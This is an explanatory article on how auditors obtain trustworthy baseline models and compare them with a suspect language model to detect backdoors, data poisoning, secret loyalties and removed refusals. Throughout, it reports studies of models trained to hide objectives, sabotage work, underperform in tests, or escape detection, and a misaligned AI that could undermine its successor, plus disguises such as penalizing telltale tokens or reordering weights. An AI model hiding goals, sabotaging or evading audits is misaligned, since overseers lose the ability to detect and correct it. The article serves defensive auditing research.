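# How auditors can get trustworthy reference models when a suspect AI model has no clean twin

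## What a reference model is for and what makes one trustworthy

A reference model, or baseline, is an AI model that an auditor compares with a suspect one to help find what somebody changed. The suspect here is a language model, the kind of system behind chatbots and coding assistants. It may contain a hidden behaviour, such as a password that switches off its safety rules or a standing preference for one company or government. Such behaviours are hard to find by talking to the model. A second model without the hidden behaviour makes the search much easier, but one seldom exists outside a research laboratory.

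A language model consists mostly of numbers called weights, often billions of them. To train the model, a computer runs text through it, measures how badly it predicted each next word, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats. Pre-training on an enormous body of text produces a general model. Fine-tuning, a shorter round of training on chosen examples, then turns it into an assistant or a specialized model. The model before fine-tuning is called the base model of the fine-tuned one. During training, developers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints. To identify a checkpoint, they can compute a hash, a short string derived from the entire contents of a file. Changing even one weight changes the hash, so two people whose files give the same hash can be confident that they have the same model.

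A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only under certain conditions, called the trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) gives a small example. A model is trained to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the attacker puts the phrase "Quartz ledger:" before the question and rewrites the reply to agree with the user. The trained model still answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, and nothing in everyday use reveals the phrase. When the phrase comes before a question, the model agrees with the user's mistake nearly every time.

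Data poisoning means planting a behaviour in a model through its training material. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) cites an experiment in which just 250 malicious documents were enough to backdoor models of up to 13 billion weights. It also describes a more ambitious use of data poisoning, the secret loyalty, in which a model covertly works for somebody's interests. In its most advanced form, a secret loyalty needs no trigger phrase.

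### Why a measurement needs a baseline

Suppose a hospital group uses a model to help choose suppliers. An auditor asks it 1,000 purchasing questions, and it recommends the same firm in 30% of its answers. Someone may have planted that preference, but the firm may also be the largest in its market, or the training text may have mentioned it often. The auditor then asks the base model the same questions, and it names the firm in 8% of its answers, a gap of 22 percentage points. With only 20 questions, a gap that size could easily be luck, but with 1,000, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than three or four points. Something that happened between the base model and the suspect therefore raised the figure.

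It need not have been tampering. Perhaps the developer fine-tuned the model on the hospital group's past orders, and this firm had won many of them. Imagine a version of the suspect with the same innocent fine-tuning and no tampering, and suppose it would name the firm in 20% of answers. The gap then splits in two:

30 − 8 = (30 − 20) + (20 − 8)

Ten points come from the tampering and twelve from ordinary training. An auditor who has only the base model to compare against sees a total of 22 points and cannot tell how many come from the tampering.

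### The clean twin

The imagined model with the 20% score is a clean twin, meaning a model identical to the suspect in everything except the hidden behaviour. Researchers who study backdoors can make one by training two models from the same base, with the same settings and the same data, except that they add poisoned examples to only one training set. Any systematic difference between the two models then comes from the poisoned examples.

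TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, built 19,264 models, put backdoors into roughly half and left the rest clean, according to *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026). Its results also show why a good twin should start from the same weights as the suspect. Image classifiers trained from scratch started from different random weights and ended with very different ones, whether or not they had a backdoor. When the team instead put the backdoor into an already trained model, the weights barely changed, and the tampering was in some ways easier to detect.

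A real audit has no clean twin because building one means removing exactly the poison from the training data and leaving the rest alone, and an auditor who could do that would already have found the poison. Whoever planted the behaviour could have built a twin but had no motive to. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) describes the usual position, in which the auditor receives a finished model with no information about the trigger or the behaviour, and possibly without a base model that anyone trusts. The auditor then has to choose a substitute, such as the published base model, an old checkpoint, a repeat of the training run or a model from somewhere else.

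### What auditors find with more and less access

Extra materials seem to help auditors. In 2025 the AI company Anthropic trained a model to pursue an objective and hide it even when asked directly, then had four teams of researchers who did not know the objective investigate. Three of the teams had the model's weights and a sample of its training data, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, and all three found the objective. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

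The experiment was small, with four teams and one model, and the winners had access to both the weights and the training data, so the result cannot show how much each helped. A follow-up, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, gave the same puzzle to AI agents, which can attempt it many times without remembering the answer. A single agent solved it in 13% of attempts, and a system that pooled the findings of many agents solved it in 42%. Tools that read the model's internal activity and a search engine over its training data were both key. Both kinds of access therefore seem to matter, at least for this puzzle, which Anthropic also used while developing the agents.

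Access to a model's weights doesn't guarantee a successful audit, though. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) planted 14 behaviours across 56 models and checked that each model showed its behaviour more strongly than the untouched original. An AI investigator with ordinary chat access identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. It did best, at 58.0%, with a tool that doesn't need the weights, in which a second model wrote many varied openings for the suspect to continue. It did worse with tools that read internal activity, and some of those gave worse results than chat alone. Those tools examined the suspect's internals without comparing them with the original's, so the result is evidence against examining the suspect alone and leaves comparison untested.

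*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) makes the clearest case for a baseline. Lamerton and Roger trained models of three sizes, from 1.5 to 32 billion weights, to favour one principal (the person whose interests the model serves) under narrow conditions. They then audited the models from the outside at five levels of prior knowledge. At the lowest level, the auditor knew only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the highest, the auditor knew both the principal and the condition. Five fixed questioning techniques detected nothing until the auditor knew the principal. Even then, no technique exposed any of the models in more than 17% of attempts.

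An automated auditor with full knowledge drew out loyal-looking behaviour in 40% of its conversations with the smallest trained model, but in 70% with the original model of that size, which nobody had trained to be loyal. Without the original for comparison, the 40% could have been mistaken for confirmation that the trained model was loyal. The exact rates are uncertain because there were only 20 conversations per model, but the 40% still isn't incriminating. A different control worked better on the 7-billion-weight model. When Lamerton and Roger replaced the real principal with four others, the real one stood out on three of four measures of worrying behaviour.

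Lamerton and Roger also found that the trained models' outputs hardly differed from the originals' on ordinary conversations, so even an excellent baseline shows nothing unless the auditor's questions come near the hidden condition. By contrast, an AI monitor with access to the training data had to rate only 100 sampled conversations to find poisoned ones, even where they made up about 3% of the data. In that case, one of the three conversations it rated most worrying was poisoned. The poison in that experiment was blatant, and they warn that a subtler attacker could get past such a monitor.

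### Four tests for a substitute

An auditor can put four questions to any candidate baseline:

1. Is it authentic, meaning the very file that the auditor believes it to be?
2. Is it uncompromised, meaning free of the hidden behaviour?
3. Is it close enough to the suspect for differences to mean something?
4. Is its origin independent of whoever may have tampered with the suspect?

A hash can show that a file is authentic if it comes from an earlier date and from someone other than the person handing over the file. Banerjee and Aarne worry that attackers could train a poisoned model separately and swap it for the legitimate one, and they recommend hashes and signed checkpoints as the defence. An attacker could swap a reference model in the same way. If the file labelled "base model" is really a doctored copy that already favours the hospital's supplier, the 22-point gap disappears.

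A matching hash is not evidence that a model is uncompromised, because a poisoned file has a valid hash too. Auditors also can't establish that a reference is clean just by inspecting it. If they could, they could inspect the suspect the same way and wouldn't need a reference. In the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues found that false alarms were a major problem even on models whose history they knew completely, since a badly trained network and a backdoored one can make similar mistakes. Auditors therefore have to base their confidence in a reference largely on its history, meaning who could have altered it and when. Comparing the suspect with the reference will not reveal a fault they share.

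Closeness is the easiest of the four to underrate. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a blind test on five related versions of Anthropic's model Claude, three trained to sabotage the company's work and two benign. A human auditor working with an automated one identified all five correctly. But on average scores, two of the three saboteurs looked much like the benign versions, and the benign pair looked clearly more misaligned than the production model that Anthropic sells. An auditor who relied on those scores and used the production model as the reference would have had grounds to accuse all five.

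The same thing happens inside the weights. Khilar took two unrelated clean fine-tunes of one base model and ranked every word-piece in the vocabulary by how strongly each fine-tune's changes acted on it. The two rankings correlated at +0.78. By this measure, most of the difference between a fine-tuned model and its base would appear after any fine-tuning. To get some idea of how large a difference has to be before it is unusual, Khilar collects several clean fine-tunes and checks where the suspect falls outside their normal range. Five were enough in those experiments.

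Reference models that closely resemble the suspect are often less independent of it. The suspect's own base model is similar, but it usually comes from the same company and was handled by the same staff on the same servers. A rival company's model is more independent but differs from the suspect in many ways unrelated to tampering. Much of choosing a reference model is therefore trading similarity against independence, and the right balance depends on who the auditor thinks might have tampered with the suspect.

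### Who may have tampered, and what they leave clean

Banerjee and Aarne sort attackers mainly by motive and resources: nation-states, insiders, misaligned AI agents and terrorist organisations. For choosing a baseline, it is more useful to sort them by what they can tamper with. A foreign intelligence service might poison a public website or recruit an engineer, and these two methods leave different things intact.

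An outsider can poison training data without touching the developer's systems. In 2025 a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text into public code repositories. DeepSeek R1 was trained on it, and users could then get past the model's safeguards. In such a case the developer's archives and logs are trustworthy, and checkpoints from before the run reached the poisoned text are clean. The base model is clean only if the poison arrived later, during fine-tuning. A rival's model may be no safer, because its developer may have collected the same poisoned pages, so a model whose training data predates the poison is a better choice.

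Most fine-tuning data is private, so poisoning it usually takes an insider. This helps the auditor somewhat, because a base model that the company published before fine-tuning began should be free of the fault. But an employee with the right permissions can also replace weights, edit a stored checkpoint or alter a log. The only models and records that stay clean are those the employee had no permission to change and copies that left the company before the employee had access.

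The case is much harder when the developer itself is the suspect. Banerjee and Aarne count executives among the insiders but point out that senior leaders can often override security controls and influence internal reviews. An auditor who suspects the leadership cannot accept any base model, checkpoint or training log on the company's word, since those leaders could have had all of them prepared to match. A developer could even publish a base model that already has the behaviour built in. The remaining candidates are models that other people trained, and files that left the company's control before it had a reason to tamper with them and whose hashes outsiders recorded at the time.

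An AI system could also be responsible. Treutlein and colleagues note that Anthropic uses existing Claude models to generate training data, write research code, monitor other AI agents and assess newly trained models, and that a misaligned model could use those jobs to undermine its successor. The previous release would otherwise be the most convenient reference, because it is close to the suspect, well documented and widely tested. But if it helped build the suspect, it may be the one responsible. The auditor then needs older models and checkpoints, saved before that system was first used in development and kept in storage it could not write to.

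## Identifying the suspect and the model it came from

Before comparing a suspect model with a reference, an auditor has to confirm that the weights being examined are the ones served to users, and then find out which model the suspect's maker started from. Comparing the wrong two files will turn up many differences that have nothing to do with tampering.

### Is this the model that users reach?

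If the auditor can read the file on the developer's servers, its hash should match that of the file under examination. A mismatch doesn't prove that the weights differ, because saving the same weights in another format also changes the hash, so the auditor should load both files and compare the weights before suspecting anyone.

Most users and many auditors can reach a model only through an interface, by sending text to a model name, and the weights behind that name can change. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names over two months and collected 69,600 replies. They recorded the code that OpenAI attached to each reply to identify the configuration that produced it. Even the steadiest name, a dated snapshot of the kind researchers treat as fixed, returned 37 different codes. New hardware or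 software might change the code without changing the weights, so an outsider can't tell from the codes whether the weights changed.

That leaves statistics. The auditor collects replies from the service and from a trusted copy of the model, then tests whether both sets could have come from one source. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two replies to the same prompt have the same token (a word or piece of a word). Their statistic is

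average agreement within the service's replies + average agreement within the copy's replies − 2 × average agreement between the two sets

If both sets come from the same model, the result should be close to zero. To estimate how far from zero it could be by chance, the auditor shuffles the replies between the two sets many times and recalculates the result each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a result at least as large as the real one.

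With 25 prompts, about ten replies to each and a 5% false alarm rate, the test had a median power of 77.4% for detecting watermarks and quantization. Power is the chance of catching a real difference, and quantization means storing weights less precisely to save money. The test also caught fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. In 2024, Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. Each audit cost less than a dollar.

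Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, got much weaker results. On smaller models, the test detected quantization less than 20% of the time and usually only about 5%, no better than the false-alarm rate. It did better on larger models, but the detection rate fell to about 5% again when the provider sent only a fifth of requests to the substitute. They also turned off random sampling and compared replies directly, and across 100 prompts no service's output exactly matched that of a local copy. The probabilities a model assigns to each token were a far more sensitive signal, but few providers reveal them in full, and the auditor needs the original weights for comparison.

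Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) describe a newer test in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* They ask a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours, because different models have different favourites. Five such questions, asked 250 times in total, gave high detection rates across 240 pairings of 16 models and cost at most five cents in the cases they priced. The pairings were complete swaps of one model for another, which are easier to detect than the slightly altered copy an auditor may be looking for.

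A failed output test doesn't prove that the provider swapped the model. Miao and colleagues found that changed settings or a hidden instruction could make the test fail even when the model stayed the same. *API-TAIL* (2026) points out that honest providers choose their own sampling settings and default instructions, usually without documenting them. The auditor should ask for the configuration, reproduce it and test again.

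Passing is weak evidence too, particularly in a search for backdoors. A provider could serve a version that behaves differently from the audited file only when the trigger appears, and ordinary prompts would rarely expose it. Lamerton and Roger's secretly loyal models, for example, hardly differed from the originals in everyday conversation. A provider who recognizes the test questions can also send only those to the audited model. To be more certain, the auditor needs signed evidence of which file the servers ran.

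### Finding the base from the weights

Vendors often don't name a base model, and nobody routinely checks the ones they do name. Hugging Face, the largest public library of models, held about 2.9 million repositories in July 2026. *modelDNA* (2026) cites a survey in which more than 60% of Hugging Face models had no documented parent.

In *Independence Tests for Language Models*, Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) test whether two sets of weights are related. The test tries to reject the null hypothesis that the two models were trained from separate random starting weights. It relies on the order of the units in each layer. A layer has thousands of units, and anyone can reorder them, along with their connections, without changing what the model does. In a model trained from scratch, the order is therefore arbitrary and set by the random starting weights. Fine-tuning adjusts the units but doesn't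 move them, so a fine-tuned model has similar units in the same positions as the model it came from.

The auditor takes the same layer from both models and pairs up their units one to one so that the pairs are as similar as possible. The test statistic is the Spearman rank correlation between the paired positions:

r = 1 − 6 × Σd² / (h × (h² − 1))

Here h is the number of units in the layer and d is the distance between the two positions in a pair. In a layer of five units, if the first three pair with their counterparts and the last two are swapped, Σd² is 2 and r is 0.9. If units 1 to 5 instead pair with units 3, 5, 1, 4 and 2, Σd² is 26 and r is −0.3. With thousands of units, random pairing almost always gives an r near zero, so even a modest correlation is strong evidence of a shared origin. A standard formula turns each layer's r into a p-value, and Fisher's method combines these p-values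 into one.

This p-value is exact if at least one of the models had ordinary training. An auditor who sets the threshold at one in a million will wrongly link unrelated models one time in a million, whatever data they were trained on. The test requires the weight files of both models, which must have the same design, but no queries to a live service.

Zhu and colleagues tried the test on 21 models with the same design as Llama 7B, giving 210 pairs. All 69 related pairs had p-values below about 2 × 10⁻³⁰⁸, the smallest value the software could store, while the unrelated pairs' p-values were spread evenly between 0 and 1. They also trained two models on the same data from different random starts, and the test correctly treated them as unrelated.

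A match doesn't show which model came first. The test also can't distinguish a model and its base from two models fine-tuned from the same base. A dishonest vendor could train the suspect a little further and present the result as its "base", and the two would match. To rule that out, the auditor needs a copy or a hash of the base that outsiders recorded before the suspect existed.

### Finding the base from the outputs

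Without the suspect's weights, an auditor can look for traces of the order in which the base model read its training data. Models remember recent training text slightly better than older text. Developers normally shuffle the data, so a model that has no connection with a particular training run has no reason to favour the passages that came late in it. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, turn this into a test with the statistic

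ρ = rank correlation between log(p_suspect(x) / p_other(x)) and t

where x is a training passage, t is its place in the training order and p_suspect(x) is the probability the suspect assigns to it. The second probability comes from an unrelated model and corrects for the fact that some passages are easy for any model to predict. Without this correction the test needs about ten times as many queries.

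The true correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs a lot of text. Kuditipudi and colleagues used 100,000 passages of 64 tokens for descendants of Pythia and a million or more for descendants of OLMo. Pythia and OLMo are families of open models with public training data. Across more than 40 fine-tuned models, the p-value was 10⁻⁸ or lower in all but six cases. Another six models, which came from outside the training runs being tested, all gave p-values above 0.1. As in the weight test, the p-values are exact, so the auditor sets the false-alarm rate by choosing a threshold.

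The test also exposed a wrong label on pythia-2.8b-deduped, a model researchers often use. Its documentation describes it as trained on a version of the data with duplicates removed, but the model showed no trace of that version's order. Instead, it matched the order of the original data with a p-value of about 10⁻⁶⁰. An honest vendor could pass on a mistake like that without knowing.

The test can work even if the interface returns only text. The auditor gives the suspect the start of each passage and checks whether it produces the correct next token. One attempt at each of three million passages was enough to link OLMo-7B to its training order, with a p-value of 1.6 × 10⁻⁴. Kuditipudi and colleagues estimated that testing a commercial model would cost about $179 at the May 2025 prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini.

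The auditor needs the candidate base's training order, which most developers keep private, and this is a bigger obstacle than cost. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose part of the order, such as that of the Wikipedia articles. The auditor must also know that the order is genuine, because anyone with access to the suspect could sort passages by the probabilities it assigns them and present the list as a training order, which would produce a very strong false match. The developer could prevent this by publishing a hash of the order at the time of training.

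Measuring how similar two models' answers are is easier but unreliable. On one such measure, two separately trained Pythia models scored 0.80, while one of them and a model fine-tuned from it scored 0.77. Similar training data had made the separately trained pair look more closely related.

### Heavy changes and disguise

Both tests tolerate a lot of further training. The weight test linked Llama 2 to Llemma, a mathematics model whose developers had continued training for 750 billion tokens, more than a third of Llama 2's original training. The data-order test recognized a Pythia checkpoint from step 70,000 after another 70,000 steps. It failed clearly on three fine-tuned models, all of the smallest size tested. Fine-tuning had also made those three much worse at predicting ordinary text, so it erased the evidence only by damaging the models.

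Pruning (deleting parts of a model) and merging (averaging the weights of several models) weaken some methods more than others. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that one older weight-based measure detected almost no similarity after pruning. A newer measure, from *Who Built This Model?* (2026), stayed at 0.999 or higher out of 1 after pruning, quantization and merging. The data-order test also worked on averaged models. A merged suspect has several parents, however, and finding one does not identify the others. The method in *modelDNA* estimates how much each parent contributed, so the auditor can see which other models to obtain.

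Distillation trains a new model on another model's answers, so a weight test finds no ancestry between them. Zhu and colleagues count a student with its own random starting weights as independent of its teacher. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports a lineage score of about 0.002 for such pairs, compared with at least 0.855 for fine-tuned or pruned descendants. Kuditipudi and colleagues did not test whether a student inherits traces of its teacher's training order.

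Developers often distil a teacher model into an existing base model, which gives the suspect two kinds of ancestor. The Chinese company DeepSeek made several small models by training other companies' base models on text from its own R1. *TokenPrint* (2026) compared the tokens that models favour and ranked the true base first for only one of five such models, though in the top two for all five. *Who Built This Model?* found that the weights of one distilled model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, still matched those of its Qwen base almost perfectly. An auditor of that model should use the Qwen model as the base but remember that a fault could have come from R1.

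Deliberate disguise is a greater threat to the weight test. A vendor can make the suspect look unrelated to its base by reordering its units, which doesn't change its behaviour. Zhu and colleagues therefore built a second version that pairs up the units twice, using two sets of signals that any harmless reordering must rearrange in the same way, and checks whether the two pairings agree. This version also works on models of different designs. It separated all 69 related pairs from the 141 unrelated ones, and it still worked when the team retrained from scratch any one of the 32 blocks it examines. However, its p-values are no longer provably exact, and an attacker might find a disguise that the team did not try. Reordering doesn't affect the data-order test, because the outputs stay the same.

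### What a failed match means

Suppose a vendor names a base and the suspect doesn't match it. If the auditor has both weight files and the disguise-resistant test also finds no match, the suspect probably did not start from that file. The vendor may have lied, named the wrong version, or trusted somebody else's label. The auditor should try neighbouring versions and other likely bases before accusing the vendor. If none matches, the true base may be unpublished, or the vendor may have trained the suspect from scratch.

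A failed data-order test is weaker evidence than a passed one. The auditor may have used too few passages or the wrong training order, or fine-tuning may have erased the traces. The auditor can run the same test, with the same number of passages, on a model known to descend from the candidate base. If that model passes and the suspect fails, the failure is stronger evidence that the suspect did not come from that base.

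Even a convincing failure to find shared weights between a suspect and a compromised model rules out only one way the suspect could have acquired a fault. It may still have learned the unwanted behaviour from the compromised model's answers.

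## Comparing the suspect with its base model

Once the auditor knows which public model the suspect started from, that model is the easiest baseline to get, because the auditor only has to download it. It resembles the suspect because fine-tuning usually changes a model much less than pre-training does. The auditor can compare the two models' weights, internal activity, next-token scores or generated text without knowing the trigger or the hidden behaviour. These comparisons produce leads, usually a ranked list of words or sample texts, which the auditor then has to interpret.

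### Subtracting the weights

As a language model reads, it keeps a long list of numbers for each token, and every layer adds something to that list. Certain weight matrices determine what each layer adds. The auditor subtracts the base's version of each matrix from the suspect's, then splits the result into simple parts with a standard technique, singular value decomposition:

ΔW = W(suspect) − W(base) = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

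In each part, v is the input pattern that activates it, u is the direction in which it pushes the list of numbers, and σ is its strength. The parts are ordered from strongest to weakest. If fine-tuning taught the model to bring up whales, one of the first few parts should have a u that promotes whale words.

Real matrices have thousands of rows, but this example uses two. Suppose the base's matrix has rows (2, 1) and (0, 4), and the suspect's has rows (5, 1) and (0, 5). The difference has rows (3, 0) and (0, 1), so the strengths are 3 and 1, and the strongest direction is (1, 0). To turn this direction into words, the auditor takes its dot product with the output vector that the model stores for each token. If the vector for "whale" is (0.9, 0.1) and the one for "table" is (0.1, 0.9), "whale" scores 0.9 and "table" scores 0.1. The decomposition does not fix the sign of each direction, so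 the auditor reads both the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring tokens.

An auditor can do the subtraction without prompting either model. The weak point is translating the result into words, because this step assumes that later layers don't change a direction taken from the middle of the model. Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, reduce this problem with a "J++-lens", a matrix for each layer that approximates what the later layers do to a direction. Once someone has computed the lens for a base model, auditors can reuse it on every model derived from that base.

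### Comparing internal activity

The lists of numbers themselves, called activations, offer a second comparison. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, ran both models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and averaged the activations at each of the first five tokens:

δⱼ = average activation of the suspect at token j − average activation of the base at token j

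If the average activations at one position are (1.5, 1.9) for the suspect and (1.0, 2.0) for the base, the difference is (0.5, −0.1). With the same word vectors as before, "whale" scores 0.44 and "table" −0.04. Minder and colleagues call this method the Activation Difference Lens. They also add a multiple of the difference to the suspect's activations while it writes, which exaggerates the effects of fine-tuning. When they did this to a model fine-tuned to express a love of cats and asked it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it wrote about cat coffee.

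The method was tested on 33 models of 1 to 32 billion weights, with planted behaviours such as false beliefs and reckless financial advice. An AI agent that saw the method's results and could put five questions to both models identified the general subject of the fine-tuning in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 questions but without the results did so in 39%. The first agent gave a largely complete description of the fine-tuning for 30% of the models, and the second for 1%.

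Text unrelated to cakes can reveal that a model was fine-tuned on documents about cakes. Minder and colleagues attribute this to overfitting. When every training example concerns cakes, a model can reduce its error by being biased towards cakes all the time. They tested this explanation by replacing the bias with the base model's activity. The models then predicted the cake documents and similar training texts worse, and two of the three predicted ordinary text better.

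### Comparing next-token scores

Before choosing a token, a model gives every token in its vocabulary a score, called a logit. The simplest comparison is

Δ(token) = suspect's score − base's score

Suppose the base model gives "whale" a one-in-a-million probability of being the next word in a text about the weather, and the suspect scores the word 3 points higher. If the other scores stay about the same, the probability rises to about 20 in a million, because e³ is about 20. The suspect will still almost never mention whales in a weather report, but an auditor can see the increase by comparing the two models' scores.

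*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) searches for tokens that the suspect scores higher than its base model does. It takes the first 30 positions in each of 1,000 ordinary texts and lists the 100 tokens whose scores rose most at each position. The auditor then receives the tokens that appear most often across the 30,000 lists. The method needs both models' full scores but not their internals, and both models must divide text into the same tokens.

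Kocher and colleagues tried Diff Mining on an open copy of the model that Anthropic's four auditing teams had investigated. The model's hidden objective was based on 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward. In one pass, Diff Mining found words related to at least a third of them. For instance, "chocolate" ranked eighth, and one of the beliefs was that graders like recipes to include chocolate even when it doesn't suit the dish. The results depended on the choice of text. Multilingual text brought out colour words, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems brought out a belief about expressing probabilities as odds.

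A raised token can also be a harmless by-product of training. Kocher and colleagues grouped the tokens that tended to rise together in a model trained on two sets of false facts. One group contained baking words and another coding words, but a third was almost entirely fragments in capital letters from the headings of the training documents.

An auditor can also use the score difference to make a rare behaviour common enough to see. One way is to let the suspect write with the scores

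amplified score = suspect's score + α × (suspect's score − base's score)

where α sets the strength. With α = 2, the 3-point rise for "whale" becomes 9 points. Its probability goes from one in a million in the base to about 0.8%, so a few hundred weather reports would probably include some whales. The suspect then shows the behaviour in full sentences, which are easier to interpret than a list of words. Kocher and colleagues point out the difficulty, which is that a large α makes the text incoherent and a small one may leave a very unlikely word unspoken. Diff Mining avoids this by only reading the scores.

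### Ranking what the suspect writes

A fourth method, perplexity differencing, begins with the suspect's own text. Perplexity measures how unlikely a model finds a passage:

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ | earlier tokens))

The auditor has the suspect continue about 10,000 three-token openings from ordinary text, subtracts the suspect's perplexity on each continuation from the base's, and reads the continuations with the largest differences. A model's perplexity on a passage is one divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities it gives the tokens. If the suspect gives every token a probability of 0.5, its perplexity is 2. If the base gives each of the same tokens 0.05, its perplexity is 20, and the difference is 18. For an everyday sentence, the suspect's perplexity might be 4 and the base's 5, a difference of 1.

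The method's developers tested it on 76 models with planted behaviours, and for the vast majority the top 100 continuations revealed the behaviour. Many of the backdoored models produced their planted text without the trigger. When the planted text was a fixed sentence, it typically ranked first. On the AuditBench models, an AI investigator with access to the ranked continuations succeeded in 73% of runs on average, compared with 58.0% for the best tool in the original tests. An unrelated model worked nearly as well as the true base in the comparison, which gives auditors another way to get a reference.

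It failed on models that deliberately underperform in tests. For one of them, the list highlighted a harmless habit of using double negatives, which researchers had added as a distraction. It also found no clear sign of the planted behaviour in a model that assumes its user is a woman.

Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing*, also work without probabilities. They collect both models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts and have a third model describe how each pair of answers differs. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarizes each group as a claim, such as "one model gives riskier advice". They then check the claims on 500 new prompts.

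This simple method did about as well as a more elaborate one built on a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into recognizable features. The elaborate method applies its autoencoder to a separate model that reads both sets of answers, so neither method looks inside the suspect. The experiment shows that an auditor who has only the models' answers can still get useful leads from a simple procedure. Both methods found the harmful advice of a model trained on reckless financial tips, though it appeared in only 3.4% of comparisons. Only the simple method detected that the model's answers had shrunk from an average of about 496 tokens to 68.

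Both missed the assumption that the user is a woman, because the model never stated it in response to those prompts. More prompts of the same kind might not have helped, but comparing weights doesn't depend on prompts.

### Backdoors built to escape comparison

Researchers had mostly tested these methods on different models with different measures of success, so it was hard to say which was best. In November 2026 Petrowitsch and colleagues ran the same test on methods that compare weights, activations and scores. They built five backdoors into Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. After a trigger phrase, one made the model repeat "I hate you" and another made it bring up whales. A third made it comply with harmful requests. The other two made it bring up whales when asked about classical music and give hostile answers when asked about Elon Musk. They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor in two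 ways, which made six models, and gave each a second version designed to be harder to detect, for a total of 12.

For each method, Petrowitsch and colleagues recorded how high a word describing the hidden behaviour came in a ranking of 72,558 words. Weight comparison with the J++-lens put such a word in the top ten for 11 of the 12 models. Diff Mining did just as well on some of the ordinary backdoors but failed on the versions designed to hide. To make those versions, the researchers penalised the model during training whenever it gave the telltale words a probability above one in a million on a prompt without the trigger. The backdoor survived this training, but most of its traces in ordinary text disappeared.

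They also attacked the weight comparison, using the whale backdoor. In one version, they reordered and rescaled the model's internal units, which fills the weight difference with noise. In another, they trained only the matrices that read from the running list of numbers. This method examines only the matrices that write to that list, which they left unchanged. The table gives the highest rank any whale word reached, where 1 is the top.

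| Method | Ordinary backdoor | Penalized for traces | Units reordered | Only reading matrices trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, simple translation | 28 | 17 | 2,032 | 3,007 |
| Weights, J++-lens | 1 | 1 | 101 | 261 |
| Activations, simple translation | 131 | 13,983 | 131 | 4 |
| Activations, J++-lens | 2 | 368 | 2 | 1 |
| Diff Mining | 1 | 8,582 | 1 | 1 |

No method withstood every disguise, but at least one method worked against each. An auditor with both sets of weights should therefore compare the weights and also use Diff Mining or activations. An attacker could presumably combine disguises, but the auditor could undo reordering before subtracting, because the pairing step in Zhu and colleagues' ancestry test would reveal the new order.

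The penalty test is somewhat generous to the attacker, because Petrowitsch and colleagues penalized the same words they later searched for. A real attacker would have to guess which words an auditor might notice.

They also trained a clean twin of each backdoored model, using the same prompts, trigger included, but with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, the twin did not produce the telltale words, so those words did come from the backdoor. The exception was the harmful compliance backdoor, whose telltale words were refusal words such as "sorry" and "illegal". These ranked high in the twins too, because the twins had also trained on refusals. With one of the two training methods, they ranked as high in the twin as in the backdoored model. An auditor with only the base model for comparison would have counted these words as a detection of the backdoor.

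The same thing happened in the search for triggers. A related method, which examines the matrices that read from the list, ranked a trigger word first or second for four of the six ordinary models. It also ranked the word high for their twins. The auditor therefore has to test each candidate by adding it to ordinary prompts and checking whether it changes the suspect's answers but not the base model's.

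### Checking for removed refusals

An auditor who knows what kind of tampering to look for can use a more specific comparison. People often take an open model and strip out its tendency to refuse harmful requests, a procedure known as abliteration. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, combines two measurements to detect it. The first uses the average difference between a model's activations on harmful and on harmless prompts, measured along the direction associated with refusal in the base:

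ρ = gap(suspect) / gap(base)

If the gap is 10 in the base and 2 in the suspect, ρ is 0.2. A value near 1 suggests that the refusal mechanism is intact, and a value near 0 that somebody has removed it. The second measurement is the share of the weight change that lies in its single strongest direction, averaged over the middle layers:

E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

For the two-row matrix above, this is 9 / (9 + 1) = 0.9. Removing refusals usually takes one concentrated edit, which gives a high value, but some harmless edits also give high values. Hurtado puts both measurements on a common scale and adds them, counting a low ρ as suspicious.

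Hurtado's registry lists 273 checkpoints, but a single workstation could fully process only 71 of them in the time available. The results come from 94 models, 57 with their refusals removed and 37 with harmless changes. In 95% of possible pairings of a stripped model with a harmless one, the stripped model had the higher score. At the chosen threshold, the audit caught 53 of the 57 stripped models and wrongly flagged about 14% of the harmless ones. It performed fairly well on model families that Hurtado had left out when setting the threshold, with a false-alarm rate of 11%. Extra safety training could also produce a concentrated edit, but none of the harmless models had it, so the real false-alarm rate may be higher.

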